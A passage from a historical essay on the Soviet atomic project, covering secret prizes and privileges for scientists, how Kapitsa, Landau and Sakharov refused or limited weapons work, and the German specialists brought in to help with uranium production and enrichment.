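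Holloway does not think the list existed. He told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that nobody had ever found one, but that the story showed that the scientists believed their own fate depended on the test.

The order of the awards doesn't show whether they followed a list of people to reward or a list of people to blame, because Kurchatov and Khariton had the most responsibility and would have come first on either. More than three years before the test, the 1946 decree had set a million roubles and the title of Hero as the reward for a working bomb, which is enough to explain why they received the top prize.

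The scientists still had reason to find the story plausible. Artemov describes a factory that supplied the uranium enrichment plant in the Urals with a vacuum-pump valve that the project judged defective. The factory's managers went on trial, and the head of the ministry department above them lost his job. Sakharov recalled that Beria treated the leading physicists with far more respect, but they knew something of what he had done to others.

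### More prizes, smaller sums

The government awarded more secret prizes as the project produced better bombs, enriched uranium and finally a thermonuclear weapon. Kozlov's figures show how the distribution of prizes changed.

| Main occasion | Laureates | Cash set aside, in roubles | Largest award to one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bomb, October 1949 | 177 | 16.5 million | 1,000,000 |
| Improved bombs, enrichment and uranium supply, December 1951 | 390 | 6.9 million | 500,000 |
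| Hydrogen bomb and new atomic bombs, December 1953 | about 400 | 10.3 million | 500,000 |

The 1949 payments averaged about 93,000 roubles per laureate, compared with 18,000 in 1951 and 26,000 in 1953. The 1949 average is rough because it includes money paid to people without the title and excludes earlier payments. Even so, by the early 1950s the state was clearly giving smaller sums to many more people. The 1951 winners included prospectors who had found uranium in Ukraine, the North Caucasus and Central Asia, and the 1953 winners included five people who had filmed the tests.

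A few people at the top continued to receive large rewards. In 1951 the physicist Isaak Kikoin received 500,000 roubles, a car, a furnished dacha and a double salary. Sakharov and Tamm got the same package in 1953. Both were theorists, whereas most of the top winners of 1949 had run laboratories or designed equipment. Artemov describes the hydrogen bomb as more of a scientific problem than an engineering one, which may be why two theorists received the top awards in 1953.

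In 1953 the government also set aside 10 million roubles for staff who did not win a Stalin Prize, almost as much as the sum for the laureates. This suggests that officials had come to see the bonuses as a way to reward a whole industry, though each worker's share must have been small.

These prizes cost the state very little. The cash awarded in 1949, 1951 and 1953, including a smaller set of awards for a heavy-water reactor, came to about 48 million roubles. That was about a quarter of one per cent of the project's original investment plan for 1950 to 1954, which started at 20 billion roubles and rose to 27 billion a year later. The prize total leaves out houses, cars and higher salaries. An unfinished car factory in Novosibirsk had already cost more, 60 million roubles, when the Special Committee decided in September 1948 to take over its site for a uranium plant without telling the ministry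 that was building it.

### A house in a ruined country

In 1946 the state could provide cash more easily than building materials or skilled builders. According to Weapons and Warfare, the war had left tens of thousands of village families sheltering in holes dug beneath their ruined houses. That year Stalin had an eight-room house built for Kurchatov at his laboratory in Moscow, and Italian craftsmen fitted it with parquet floors, marble fireplaces and wood panelling. The account is unsigned and gives no source for the Italians, so the details may be exaggerated.

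The state built Kurchatov's house three years before it had a bomb to reward him for. He and everyone who worked for him could see from it that Stalin meant what he had said in January. The house also kept Kurchatov next to his laboratory.

Most scientists lived better because of where they worked. The closed cities eventually had their own schools, hospitals and concert halls, and shops with food and clothing that were first-class by Soviet standards. The plutonium workers of Chelyabinsk-40 had special supplies too. Less fortunate Russians called the residents *chocolatniki*, roughly "the chocolate people". In 1953 Lazar Kaganovich, one of Stalin's closest associates, complained that the atomic cities had become like "health resorts".

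The project could provide this because it had first claim on all resources. Artemov notes that its plans had to be carried out regardless of how well the rest of the economy was supplied. But Beria and other members of the Special Committee also had to run the country, so they sometimes refused the project's requests. After Beria's arrest in 1953, Zavenyagin complained that when the project's managers asked for new construction, Beria had told them they were spending too much and should keep to the five-year plan.

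Unlike the prizes, housing and supplies did not depend on whether a scientist's part of the work succeeded. He received them when he arrived and lost them if he left. His family also benefited from them. A dacha "in any part of the Soviet Union" was worth less to someone who could not freely leave a closed city.

### Shelter for physics

The project could also offer protection from the political campaigns of the late 1940s, which were dangerous for educated people, though no decree listed this benefit. In November 1948 Stalin had the government disband the Jewish Anti-Fascist Committee, which had raised support for the Soviet war effort. Kretchetnikov's *Witch hunt after the Holocaust* describes how many well-known Soviet Jews lost their jobs, freedom or lives in the repression that followed.

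*Ideological Pressure on Science in the Soviet Union* (Pechenkin, 2024) describes how physicists faced accusations of "idealism" and of "cosmopolitanism", which meant too much respect for foreign science. Some of the accusers were physicists and chemists themselves. At meetings in the research institutes they soon moved from the first charge to the second, because few of them had the philosophical training to argue about quantum mechanics and it was much easier to accuse a colleague of bowing to the West. The political leadership supported them only on the charge of cosmopolitanism, because it did not want to damage the science itself.

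The cancelled conference of 1949 could have turned these attacks into official policy. One story about how it was stopped has Fock at the Kremlin blackboard; in another, Kurchatov stopped it. In this second account, Beria suggested to Kurchatov that relativity and quantum mechanics should be purged, and Kurchatov immediately replied that the bomb's design was based on both. Beria then told Stalin, and the conference was called off.

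Golovin, Kurchatov's deputy, told this second story to the physicist Eduard Kruglyakov, who put it in a book, and Kowalski passed it on in a message to a physics mailing list. It may be true in outline, since Kurchatov did deal with Beria directly and the argument was a good one. But it attributes the decision to one clever reply, and the conference may equally have ended in a negotiated compromise. Leading physicists had been seeking the protection of senior politicians for some time, and the leadership had its own reasons to avoid a quarrel with them a few months before the test.

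The outcome is more certain than the anecdotes. Pechenkin finds that the campaigns in physics and chemistry, unlike Lysenko's in biology, did not destroy research on a large scale.

This protection was an unusual reward because it also covered people who had not worked on the bomb. Once the conference was off, a university lecturer who taught relativity was safer too, so a physicist who cared only about the survival of his subject could leave the weapons work to others. Personal protection, such as Khariton and Lev Altshuler had, lasted only while the project needed the person, but it may have been worth more than a car to someone with a vulnerable background.

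It also affected whom the project could hire. Holloway has seen a personnel report that criticised Khariton for giving too much weight to people's professional qualifications and too little to their political orientation, but Khariton kept his post.

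## Kapitsa, Landau and Sakharov: three physicists who did not volunteer

Pyotr Kapitsa was one of the two physicists on the Special Committee, and he wanted to leave it. On 3 October 1945 he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union could not buy scientists the way capitalist America could, and that they would serve with enthusiasm only if politicians respected them. Almost four months later, Stalin promised Kurchatov that scientists would live well.

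Pyotr Kapitsa, Lev Landau and Andrei Sakharov all worked on the bomb project, though none of them volunteered. Kapitsa left after four months and later lost his institute. Landau did the calculations that officials assigned him and left after Stalin died. Sakharov turned down two invitations, but the government assigned him to the work anyway, and he came up with the design for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. Few other physicists left so much evidence of what they wanted and what they did, so these three cases are a good test of Holloway's claim that scientists could refuse to join.

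### Kapitsa before the bomb

Kapitsa was living in the Soviet Union against his will. He had gone to Cambridge in 1921 and worked there for thirteen years under Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus. He kept his Soviet citizenship and from 1926 visited home almost every year. At the end of one visit, in September 1934, officials told him that he could not return to Cambridge. Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, suggests that the case of George Gamow influenced the decision. Gamow, another Soviet physicist, had gone abroad for a conference in October 1933 and not returned. He lost his Soviet citizenship and made a career in the United States. By the late 1930s hardly any Soviet scientist could do the same, because the state rarely let them travel abroad.

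The state found it easier to hold Kapitsa than to get him to work. NKVD agents openly followed him for months. His apparatus was in Cambridge, and he considered leaving physics for physiology. The government founded the Institute for Physical Problems in Moscow for him and bought his equipment from Cambridge. In April 1936 he complained to the deputy premier for science that the state was like a man who takes his neighbour's violin and then spends two years hammering nails into a wall with it. He could not resume research until that autumn.

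In 1937 Kapitsa discovered that liquid helium flows without friction near absolute zero. He also invented a cheaper way to make industrial oxygen, and from the autumn of 1942 he sent Molotov desperate letters about how slowly industry was adopting it. He compared himself to a mule driver with neither a stick nor a switch, and asked for official power. In April 1943 he wrote to Stalin, and within a month the government created an oxygen department with Kapitsa as its head. By the end of the war its main plant produced about a sixth of the country's liquid oxygen, and he was a Hero of Socialist Labour.

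### The conductor and the score

When the edict of August 1945 put Kapitsa on the Special Committee, he already doubted that Kurchatov was the right man to lead the science. But his quarrel with Beria began over oxygen. A rival official named Sukov had written to Stalin that Kapitsa behaved like a monopolist and cared more about his own inventions than production. Beria quoted the letter at a government meeting and proposed Sukov as Kapitsa's deputy.

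Kapitsa complained of Beria's rudeness in his letter of 3 October. He wrote that the patriarch had once stood beside the emperor, and that the state would sooner or later have to give scientists the same rank. Because it was not yet ready to do so, he said he would rather be a monk. He asked to leave the project, but Stalin did not answer.

On 25 November Kapitsa tried again in a letter to Stalin. Holloway, who discussed the letters in The New York Review of Books after their publication in Moscow in 1989, quotes the passage that became famous among Soviet physicists. Kapitsa wrote that Beria had the conductor's baton in his hands, but a conductor "ought not only to wave the baton, but also to understand the score". In a postscript he asked Stalin to show Beria the letter, because it was useful criticism and not a denunciation.

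Most of the letter was about management. Kapitsa wanted a two-year plan for building the plants and a single approach instead of several. He wanted one person to make the decisions, advised by a small council, and a scientist's signature to be required on administrators' orders. He also thought the Soviet Union could find a cheaper and quicker route than the American one. That was reasonable, but relying on a single approach would have been risky. Kurchatov pursued plutonium and enriched uranium at the same time, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, two years after the plutonium bomb had worked. Choosing uranium alone in 1945 would therefore have greatly delayed the bomb.

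Stalin released him from the Special Committee and its Technical Council in December. He kept his institute and the oxygen department.

Kapitsa resigned because he objected to Beria's management and to copying the Americans. He was willing for the Soviet Union to have the bomb, and Holloway finds nothing in the letters to support the later view that his resignation was a moral stand against nuclear weapons. The story that Kapitsa did not want to work on the bomb came from Beria, who spread it after Stalin had shown him the letter, to make Kapitsa look unpatriotic. Western writers then repeated it as praise.

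Kozhevnikov doubts that Kapitsa wanted to resign. He points to Kapitsa's complaint that he felt responsible for everything but had no power to do things his way, and to his remark that the state should choose leaders for what they had accomplished, a common criticism of Kurchatov. On this reading, Kapitsa was asking to run the project. This is more plausible because he had got his job at the oxygen department by sending Stalin similar complaints. But he asked to leave twice, the second time "very insistently", so he was probably prepared for either answer.

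### What it cost him

Kapitsa's punishment came eight months after his release and officially had nothing to do with the bomb. On 4 April 1946 Stalin, who almost never answered Kapitsa's letters, sent him a friendly note saying they might meet some time. According to Holloway, the note alarmed Beria, who asked for permission to arrest Kapitsa. Stalin replied, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him." Holloway gives no source for the exchange, but it fits what happened next.

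That April a state commission examined Kapitsa's newest oxygen machine and found only slight defects. In May the government told the commission to review all his department's work and added new members, including three engineers whom Kapitsa considered his opponents. In June the enlarged commission reported that German machines were much more economical than Kapitsa's. Nobody had invited him to its meetings or told him the arguments against him. On 17 August Stalin signed the decree that removed Kapitsa from his institute. Anatoly Alexandrov, the physicist who later showed Beria the warm plutonium, took over the institute. Kapitsa also lost the oxygen department, which went to Sukov.

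Kozhevnikov's archival evidence does not support calling what followed house arrest, as Nuremberg.Media's *Soviet Physicist Pyotr Kapitsa Arrested* (2021) does. Kapitsa moved to his dacha near Moscow because his home in the city stood on the institute's land. He remained editor of a physics journal until 1947 and held chairs at Moscow University, with one short gap, until January 1950. He seems to have lost the last chair for staying away from Stalin's seventieth birthday celebrations. Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy of Sciences, had issued the report that the Academy used to dismiss Kapitsa from his institute, but a year later Vavilov privately asked another institute to hire him.

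At the dacha Kapitsa did theoretical work and small experiments. He also kept writing to Stalin and Malenkov, trying to interest them in the military uses of his new research, such as energy beams that could shoot down aircraft and missiles. These letters conflict with the legend that he was a pacifist. He may have refused military work later. In an account printed in Time, Nikita Khrushchev recalled asking Kapitsa why he would not work on defence. Kapitsa answered that scientists were like artists and wanted people to talk about their work. If Khrushchev remembered correctly, Kapitsa objected at least partly to secrecy.

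Kapitsa's son told PBS that his father's disgrace lasted seven years. In July 1953, within weeks of Beria's arrest, Kapitsa asked Georgy Malenkov, then the head of government, to reinstate him. In August the Academy gave official status to the laboratory at his dacha, and in January 1955 he became director of his institute again. In 1958 the government formally withdrew the report against his oxygen process, which was by then widely used at home and abroad.

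### Landau and the careful refusal

Landau worked at Kapitsa's institute, and Kapitsa got him released from prison. The NKVD had arrested Landau on 28 April 1938 with two friends, one of whom had written a leaflet calling on people to save socialism from "the criminal Stalinist clique". Kozhevnikov, in a profile of Landau for Physics World (2002), judges that the leaflet was probably genuine and that Landau had at least approved it. If so, Landau had committed a real political offence, unlike most victims of the purges.

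Kapitsa wrote to Stalin on the day Landau was arrested, describing him as an exceptional theorist with a nasty character who had made enemies by teasing important old men. The letter did not free Landau. A year later Kapitsa told Molotov that he needed Landau to explain his discoveries in liquid helium. The NKVD released Landau after Kapitsa vouched in writing for his behaviour, but it never withdrew the charges. In 1941 Landau published the theory that Kapitsa had wanted.

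Landau was in a weak position to refuse anything after the war. He was Jewish, the police still listed him as a political criminal, and Kapitsa, who had guaranteed his conduct, fell out of favour in 1946. The institute's new director, Alexandrov, held a senior position in the bomb project.

Landau did a good deal of work for the project. Kiselev (2008), in *L. D. Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project*, studied the files of the First Chief Directorate and credits him with an important contribution to the theory of heterogeneous reactors, in which the uranium sits in separate pieces inside the material that slows the neutrons. He also contributed to the calculations behind the first atomic and hydrogen bombs. His group received the data for the hydrogen bomb handwritten on both sides of a piece of graph paper.

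The secret police recorded what Landau thought about this work. In December 1957 the KGB, which had inherited the files of Beria's police, sent the head of the Central Committee's science department a report on him, compiled from informers and hidden microphones. An unverified English translation appears in the Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017). The report gives the wrong year for his arrest, so its other dates may also be unreliable. But the KGB had no obvious reason to invent his opinions, which he had good reason to hide.

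Landau called himself "an educated slave". (Kozhevnikov has "scientific slave", probably a different translation of the same words.) According to the KGB, in 1952 he was determined to do as little as possible. He said a reasonable person should stay as far as he could from practical nuclear work and use all his strength to avoid becoming deeply involved in it. But he thought that anyone who refused had to do so very carefully.

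In January 1953 Landau told a close friend why he had not refused secret work. If his passport did not record him as Jewish, he said, he would do only pure science, in which he was falling behind. The secret projects gave him "some influence". Stalin's police had recently arrested the leading Kremlin doctors, most of them Jews, and antisemitism was getting much worse, but the bomb project still sheltered its Jewish physicists. A 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books repeats Landau's joke that the atom bomb had for the first time proved a defensive weapon.

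The state hardly had to threaten Landau to keep him at work. It had made ordinary life dangerous for people like him, and the project protected him from that danger. This protection, which was a reward for willing physicists, also kept unwilling ones from leaving.

Landau withdrew two years after Stalin's death. In late March 1955 Zavenyagin, by then the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, summoned him and Vitaly Ginzburg to discuss classified work. On the way, Landau warned Ginzburg not to ask for his help with any of it. Landau later told an informer that the minister had been polite and friendly, and that everyone was quickly convinced he should not take part. He said he could not refuse an offer to talk about these matters occasionally, but "in reality, of course, there will be no talks".

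The main consequence for Landau was that the authorities kept him from travelling abroad. The KGB linked his withdrawal from weapons work to his wish to travel, which was harder for someone who knew weapons secrets. He and his collaborator Evgeny Lifshitz assumed that they were being kept at home because they might defect. In May 1957 he gave a visiting American physicist, Victor Weisskopf, a list of Soviet scientists to invite to the United States, including himself. According to the KGB, he also told Weisskopf that Tamm and, to a lesser extent, he himself had done calculations for the atomic and hydrogen bombs. Landau kept his post at the institute, but the police continued to eavesdrop on him.

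It is hard to say how much the project lost through Landau's reluctance. Kiselev found that he made an important contribution, and the KGB wrote that he carried out specific tasks in good faith. Both could be true even if he was doing as little as possible, because a modest effort by Landau was very valuable. Kozhevnikov notes that the project's managers liked to give two groups similar tasks and compare the results. This would have exposed a theorist who handed in bad calculations, but it could not show whether Landau had decided not to look for new ideas.

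### Sakharov's layer cake

Sakharov had more freedom to refuse at first because he was young and hardly known. After the war he studied under Tamm at the Lebedev Institute in Moscow. Gorelik (2002) writes in *The Metamorphosis of Andrei Sakharov* that Sakharov twice declined invitations from senior officials to join the atomic project because pure physics excited him more. Among other problems, he worked on whether muons, short-lived particles that resemble heavy electrons, could make atomic nuclei fuse. Nothing suggests that he gave the officials a moral reason or that they punished him.

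In June 1948 the government stopped asking Sakharov to join the project and named him in the decree that created Tamm's support group. The group's task was to check the hydrogen bomb calculations of Zeldovich's group, which was routine work for theorists of their ability.

Zeldovich had the advantage of intelligence material that Tamm did not know about. In 1948 Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviet Union an account of how Los Alamos understood the hydrogen bomb in 1946, when the leading idea was Edward Teller's, later called the "classical Super". Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Zeldovich's group received this material and Tamm's group did not.

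The intelligence was misleading because the classical Super was a dead end. Tamm's group calculated that Zeldovich's design would not work. Under the decree, the group only had to check the design, but by August, according to Sakharov.space, Sakharov had thought of surrounding an atomic bomb with alternating layers of fissile material and thermonuclear fuel. Physicists called this the *sloika*, or layer cake. Ginzburg then improved it by suggesting a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen as the fuel. Soon both groups were working on the new design.

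The yield of such a bomb could be very high but had a limit, whereas a Super could in theory be made any size. Teller had once had a similar idea, which he called the "alarm clock", but Holloway finds no evidence that Sakharov knew of it. Tamm's group did have some connection to the American work, since it was checking calculations by people who had read Fuchs's report, but any help this gave came from showing the group what failed.

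The bomb of August 1949 was a copy, so its designers could have succeeded with careful work and little imagination. For the layer cake, there was no design to copy. Its main ideas came from Sakharov and Ginzburg, who were working on it because a decree had assigned them to it. Conscripted scientists could therefore be original and go well beyond their orders.

Sakharov's conditions were unusually good, though. He worked at his own institute with friends, under a teacher he admired, on a problem that was interesting in itself. Landau was under the same compulsion and looked for ways to do less. The state could assign both men by decree, but this did not affect whether they cared about the result.

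Sakharov wrote in a 1988 article that he and his colleagues believed their work was "absolutely necessary as a means of achieving a balance in the world". He added that people in such cases form their moral principles collectively. This calls for caution about his motives, because it means that he came to believe in the work among others who were doing it, having earlier refused to join the project.

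The leadership was slow to use Sakharov's idea. In the summer of 1949 the leading physicists met at Sarov, decided that a hydrogen bomb was probably feasible, and recommended that Beria go ahead. Beria was busy with the atomic test and did nothing. At the end of January 1950, President Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. Beria immediately ordered draft decrees on the weapon and its lithium fuel, and Stalin signed them before the end of February. Early in 1949 the project's managers had proposed moving Sakharov to Sarov, and he went in 1950.

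### From the test site to the 1968 essay

The project tested the layer cake near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan in August 1953. Its yield was about 400 kilotons, roughly twenty times that of the first Soviet bomb. Officials had realised late that the fallout could spread over a wide area, so they evacuated many people at the last minute.

Sakharov and Zeldovich then worked out a two-stage design, the Soviet equivalent of the one Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found in the United States. The bomb was tested in November 1955 with a yield of 1.6 megatons, and the design had no practical upper limit on yield. Some historians have suspected that the Soviets learned the design from the debris of American tests. Holloway thinks they found it themselves, and his best evidence is a letter that Kurchatov, Khariton and others sent to the leadership shortly before the test. If they had copied the design,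 they would have known that the Americans had it, but they wrote that they did not know and that the size of the American explosions suggested it.

At the test site Sakharov saw birds on the ground with their eyes burned out. He wrote in his memoirs that at such a moment you begin to think about your responsibility. Kurchatov came back to Moscow saying that nobody must ever use these weapons, and from then on he worked on controlled fusion. In March 1954, before this test, he and other senior scientists had warned the leadership in a secret memorandum that a thermonuclear war could end all life on earth. Nobody suffered for it. The project's leaders could give such warnings as long as they gave them only to the government.

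Sakharov stayed in the weapons programme and kept designing bombs while he campaigned for a halt to nuclear tests and clashed with Khrushchev. He helped to design the most powerful bomb ever made, a 100-megaton weapon that the Soviet Union tested at half strength in 1961. He also supported the treaty that moved tests underground and joined the debate over missile defence. He combined weapons work with campaigning for thirteen years, and it is hard to call him either a dissident or a willing servant of the state during that time. His honours protected him to some extent, and his position gave him access to the people he wanted to persuade.

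In 1968 Sakharov sent an essay on peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom abroad, and the *New York Times* printed all of it. The authorities then removed him from secret work, which he had twice declined to enter, but did not imprison him. He turned to human rights and usually argued that the Soviet Union was breaking its own laws and the international agreements it had signed. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. In 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the government exiled him to the city of Gorky. Mikhail Gorbachev released him in 1986.

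### Who could say no

Holloway gives Sakharov as his example of someone who refused, but Sakharov's refusals lasted only until the government needed him. The cases look different when compared by what each man refused and when.

| Who and when | What he refused | How he did it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapitsa, October–November 1945 | A seat on the Special Committee, under Beria | Two private letters to Stalin | Release in December; loss of his institute from August 1946 to January 1955 |
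| Sakharov, before June 1948 | Invitations to join the atomic project | Privately, in favour of pure physics | No known penalty; assignment by decree in 1948 |
| Landau, 1952 | Any effort beyond his set tasks | Silently, except among friends | Informers reported it; no known penalty |
| Landau, March 1955 | Further classified work | In a polite meeting with the minister | Release; continued surveillance and trouble travelling |
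| Sakharov, 1968 | Silence about Soviet policy | An essay that he sent abroad | Removal from secret work; exile in 1980, after further protests |

A scientist could decline an invitation to join the project by giving a harmless reason, but once he was officially assigned, he needed somebody powerful to reverse the decision. Kapitsa could write to Stalin personally and had done so for years. A junior theorist in Tamm's group could not, and could realistically choose only how hard to work. By 1955 Stalin and Beria were both dead, and a scientist of Landau's reputation could talk his way out of the project in a single meeting.

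None of the three told Stalin's government that it ought not to have the bomb. Kapitsa complained about management, and Stalin could grant that complaint without conceding anything about the weapon. When Beria wanted to damage Kapitsa, he spread the story that Kapitsa had refused to work on the bomb at all, which is good evidence of how dangerous an open moral refusal would have been. Kozhevnikov writes that in Stalin's time political critics disappeared almost as soon as they spoke. Sakharov did not publish his essay until fifteen years after Stalin's death.

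Holloway's claim is therefore true of early and private refusals, at least by people the project could spare for the moment. It is much weaker for anyone already assigned, and for people like Landau, who had reason to fear what might happen to them outside the project. How it applied to ordinary scientists is uncertain, because a young physicist who refused in 1947 and quietly lost his post would have left little trace. The evidence comes from unusual people. Kapitsa kept his letters, the KGB bugged Landau's flat, and Sakharov became famous enough for his memoirs to be read around the world.

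In November 1980 Kapitsa wrote to Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, asking him to let the exiled Sakharov continue his scientific work. Kapitsa did not share Sakharov's politics. He argued that the state should judge people of great talent differently from ordinary people, rather than appealing to universal rights.

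## German specialists and prisoner scientists

The bomb project also employed German and Austrian specialists whom Soviet forces brought to the Soviet Union after the war, and Soviet scientists serving prison sentences. They had much less freedom than Landau, who called himself a slave but kept his flat and his post in Moscow. Most of them could leave their sites only with an escort. Some still did valuable work, and one German, Nikolaus Riehl, became a Hero of Socialist Labour.

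### How the Soviet Union found its Germans

On 23 March 1945 Beria suggested to Stalin that special teams search Germany for atomic technology and the people who had created it. Oleynikov estimates in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000) that close to 40 Soviet atomic scientists went, which must have stopped almost all work at Laboratory No. 2 for about two months. The main group reached Berlin on 3 May under Zavenyagin. Khariton, Kikoin and Lev Artsimovich, a physicist from Laboratory No. 2, wore the uniforms of NKVD colonels. During the flight, Zavenyagin asked Kikoin which German institutes might matter, and they drew up a list. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist of the German uranium project, had moved his institute to southern Germany, out of Soviet reach.

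Manfred von Ardenne, an inventor with a private laboratory in Berlin, came close to volunteering. On 10 May a Soviet general and several physicists praised his equipment, put armed guards around it and suggested that he continue his research in the Soviet Union. He agreed in writing. On 21 May he flew to Moscow, supposedly to sign an agreement about a new institute. An interpreter at the airfield asked whether he hadn't brought his children. Ten minutes after he left for the airport in Berlin, nearly 100 soldiers had arrived at the laboratory and ordered everybody to pack. They filled about 750 boxes, taking timber from a nearby bowling alley when they ran out of wood.

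Riehl was chief scientist of the Auer company, Germany's main producer of uranium metal. He had moved to a village west of Berlin in the hope that British or American troops would get there before the Soviet army. Artsimovich and Flerov found him in mid-May and asked him to come to Berlin for a few days of discussions. He spent a week in a guarded house, and in June he flew to Moscow with his family and some of his staff, remaining in the Soviet Union for ten years.

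Others had their own reasons to go. Gustav Hertz, who had won the Nobel Prize in physics in 1925, thought he could not compete with American physicists and would be more appreciated in the Soviet Union. Many less prominent people needed food and work. The physicist Heinz Barwich was 33 and unemployed, with three small children and a fourth on the way. Recruits for the laboratory at Obninsk, south-west of Moscow, signed up for two years. The chemist Peter Adolf Thiessen and his group expected to be home after a year.

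According to the official Soviet history, all the Germans came willingly under contract. The CIA, in *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957), found that some had volunteered but others had been coerced, with initial contracts of five years. The largest deportation began at 4.15 a.m. on 21 October 1946, when soldiers surrounded houses identified in advance and ordered the owners to pack and board a train. Most of the deportees worked on rockets, but they also included a group of heavy water specialists.

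The authorities also searched the prisoner-of-war camps for specialists. According to the CIA's supplement on Ardenne's institute, they screened the inmates for suitable training and had a German from the institute interview the candidates. They later offered these prisoners contracts at higher salaries. Many signed, but others feared that signing would keep them in the Soviet Union longer. Their fear had some basis, since most of the prisoners went back to the camps in 1949 to await repatriation, while Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist who signed a contract in November 1950, did not get home until 1956.

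The CIA put the number of scientists and technicians in the atomic groups at about 400. Thiessen's son told Oleynikov that nearly 300 Germans worked at Ardenne's institute alone by the late 1940s. Both figures could be right, since some of the other groups were small. Riehl's group had 14 specialists, or 31 people including their families. Higher totals, of up to 5,000, include the rocket engineers.

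### Riehl's uranium

To make reactor fuel, a plant has to purify uranium, turn it into metal and cast it. The fuel must be very pure, because impurities such as boron absorb the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going. Soviet chemists had made their first kilogram of uranium metal only in the autumn of 1944. Lowenhaupt writes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that the Germans already had experience of producing and casting the metal.

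Riehl's group worked at Plant No. 12 in Elektrostal, a former munitions factory east of Moscow, with equipment from his old company. During a visit, Zavenyagin saw a rat run by and joked, "That clearly is ours," because the Russian workmen had told him that every piece of equipment he asked about came from Germany.

The group started with its German process but soon changed it. Riehl read about a faster, ether-based way to purify uranium in a Russian translation of the Smyth Report, the official American account of the Manhattan Project. Two of his chemists, Günter Wirths and Herbert Thieme, had the method ready by June 1946. A scientist from a Moscow institute then suggested making the metal from uranium tetrafluoride instead of uranium oxide. Riehl believed the idea came from espionage, but some Russian accounts trace it to Soviet experiments in 1944. Wirths and the plant's Soviet chief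 engineer worked out the industrial process together.

According to the CIA, the plant was producing a ton of pure uranium metal a month by mid-1946, and the Germans had probably brought Soviet production of the metal forward by six to twelve months. Either output rose quickly afterwards or the monthly figure was too low, because the experimental reactor that started up that December held 46 tons of uranium. The time saved mattered because the reactors needed this metal to make plutonium for the first bomb.

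In 1949 Riehl and the plant's director became Heroes of Socialist Labour, the only people at Elektrostal to receive the title. Riehl received 700,000 roubles in awards, far more than the CIA had heard, which was that he had earned over 250,000. By 1950 the plant had nearly 10,000 workers and no longer needed its German advisers.

### The institutes on the Black Sea

Ardenne and Hertz each received an institute near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea coast of Georgia. Both worked on separating uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs, from the much more common uranium-238.

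In gaseous diffusion, a plant pumps a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The lighter uranium-235 passes through slightly faster, so each stage makes the gas a little richer in it. The first Soviet barriers were flat, and about a tenth of their pores were too large to separate the isotopes. Thiessen, at Ardenne's institute, made tubes from a fine nickel mesh coated with nickel powder. Reinhold Reichmann, a former pharmacist at Hertz's institute, made a paste of nickel, clove oil and other ingredients that he could press into tubes. These barriers worked at higher gas pressures, so a plant of the same design could produce 2 to 2.5 times as much if its compressors could handle the pressure.

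The first diffusion plant, in the Urals, had 6,200 machines but at first delivered no enriched uranium. In October 1948 the project brought in Hertz, Barwich and Thiessen, among others, and they stayed for more than a month. They did not know the official name of the place, so they called it "Kefirstadt", after the sour milk drink they received every day. Corrosion was the main problem, and Thiessen and a Soviet colleague proposed a way to coat the inside of the machines against it. Even after the repairs, the plant reached only 75 per cent uranium-235 instead of the required 90, and the project had to use Artsimovich's electromagnetic equipment for the remaining enrichment.

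Ardenne also worked on electromagnetic separation, with less success. The Soviet authorities thought highly of him, but according to the CIA his German colleagues considered him a charlatan with a talent for organising other people's research. After part of his group moved to a factory in Leningrad, the Soviet specialist Vekshinsky noticed that the team's magnet was badly adjusted and said nothing. He tested one of the German ion sources in his own magnet, where it worked well. When officials berated the Germans for failing, Artsimovich revealed what Vekshinsky had done and protested. The CIA heard this from the returned specialists, who had reason to excuse their failure, but they are unlikely to have invented Artsimovich's part in it.

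The most original German project came too late for the first bombs. Max Steenbeck and Zippe developed a light, fast-spinning centrifuge to separate uranium isotopes. In March 1948 Steenbeck returned from Moscow with an ultimatum to demonstrate separation by 1 April or stop, and his group succeeded on 21 March. The first prototype centrifuge plant did not open until 1957. Nikolai Sinyov, whose Soviet team developed the machine further, called the German design impractical and accused Zippe of taking credit for Soviet work by patenting a short centrifuge in the West. Zippe recalled spending two years in Leningrad experimenting with short centrifuges alongside Soviet colleagues.

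### Good pay and a guard at the door

The Germans lived well by the standards of the time. The two institutes occupied former holiday buildings near the sea, and in June 1945 the leading scientists and their wives had seats at the Bolshoi Theatre. A laboratory assistant who signed a contract in Leipzig in 1946 was to earn 2,500 roubles a month, or 30,000 a year, which was more than the average winner of a secret prize received in 1951. The Germans could exchange each rouble for two East German marks, and they greatly valued the regular food parcels for relatives at home.

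The leaders could also bargain. When Hertz's equipment went to a Soviet institute instead of his own, he warned that his research would be "the physics of 1900", and supplies soon improved. Ardenne obtained an agreement that his laboratory equipment did not count as war reparations, and he took it home. He used the money from a Stalin Prize to buy land in East Germany for a new private institute.

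The German specialists did not have freedom of movement. According to the CIA, guards watched them on and off duty and accompanied anyone who left the compound, and the Germans were always trying to get home. At Obninsk, however, staff could come and go until the authorities put up a fence in 1948. At about that time, two scientists there, Karl-Heinrich Riewe and a Dr Renger, declared a strike. They may have been protesting against the fence, or against being kept after their two-year contracts had run out. The authorities imprisoned both for sabotage. Riewe was sentenced to 25 years in the labour camps and essentially disappeared.

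Some prisoners of war who refused to work faced much milder consequences. The CIA's supplement on Sungul, in the Urals, describes a group who kept refusing to work at Sukhumi. The authorities transferred them to the laboratory at Sungul, where they still refused, and in 1949 sent them and many other prisoners to camps for eventual repatriation. Perhaps officials saw little point in punishing technicians who were due to go home anyway. Riewe, by contrast, was a contract scientist on an active project, where a strike could have spread.

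### Was the recruitment "very successful"?

The CIA judged that the recruitment "appears to have been very successful". Soviet officials claimed that the project had used only a few Germans, mostly second-rate, and that their contribution was insignificant.

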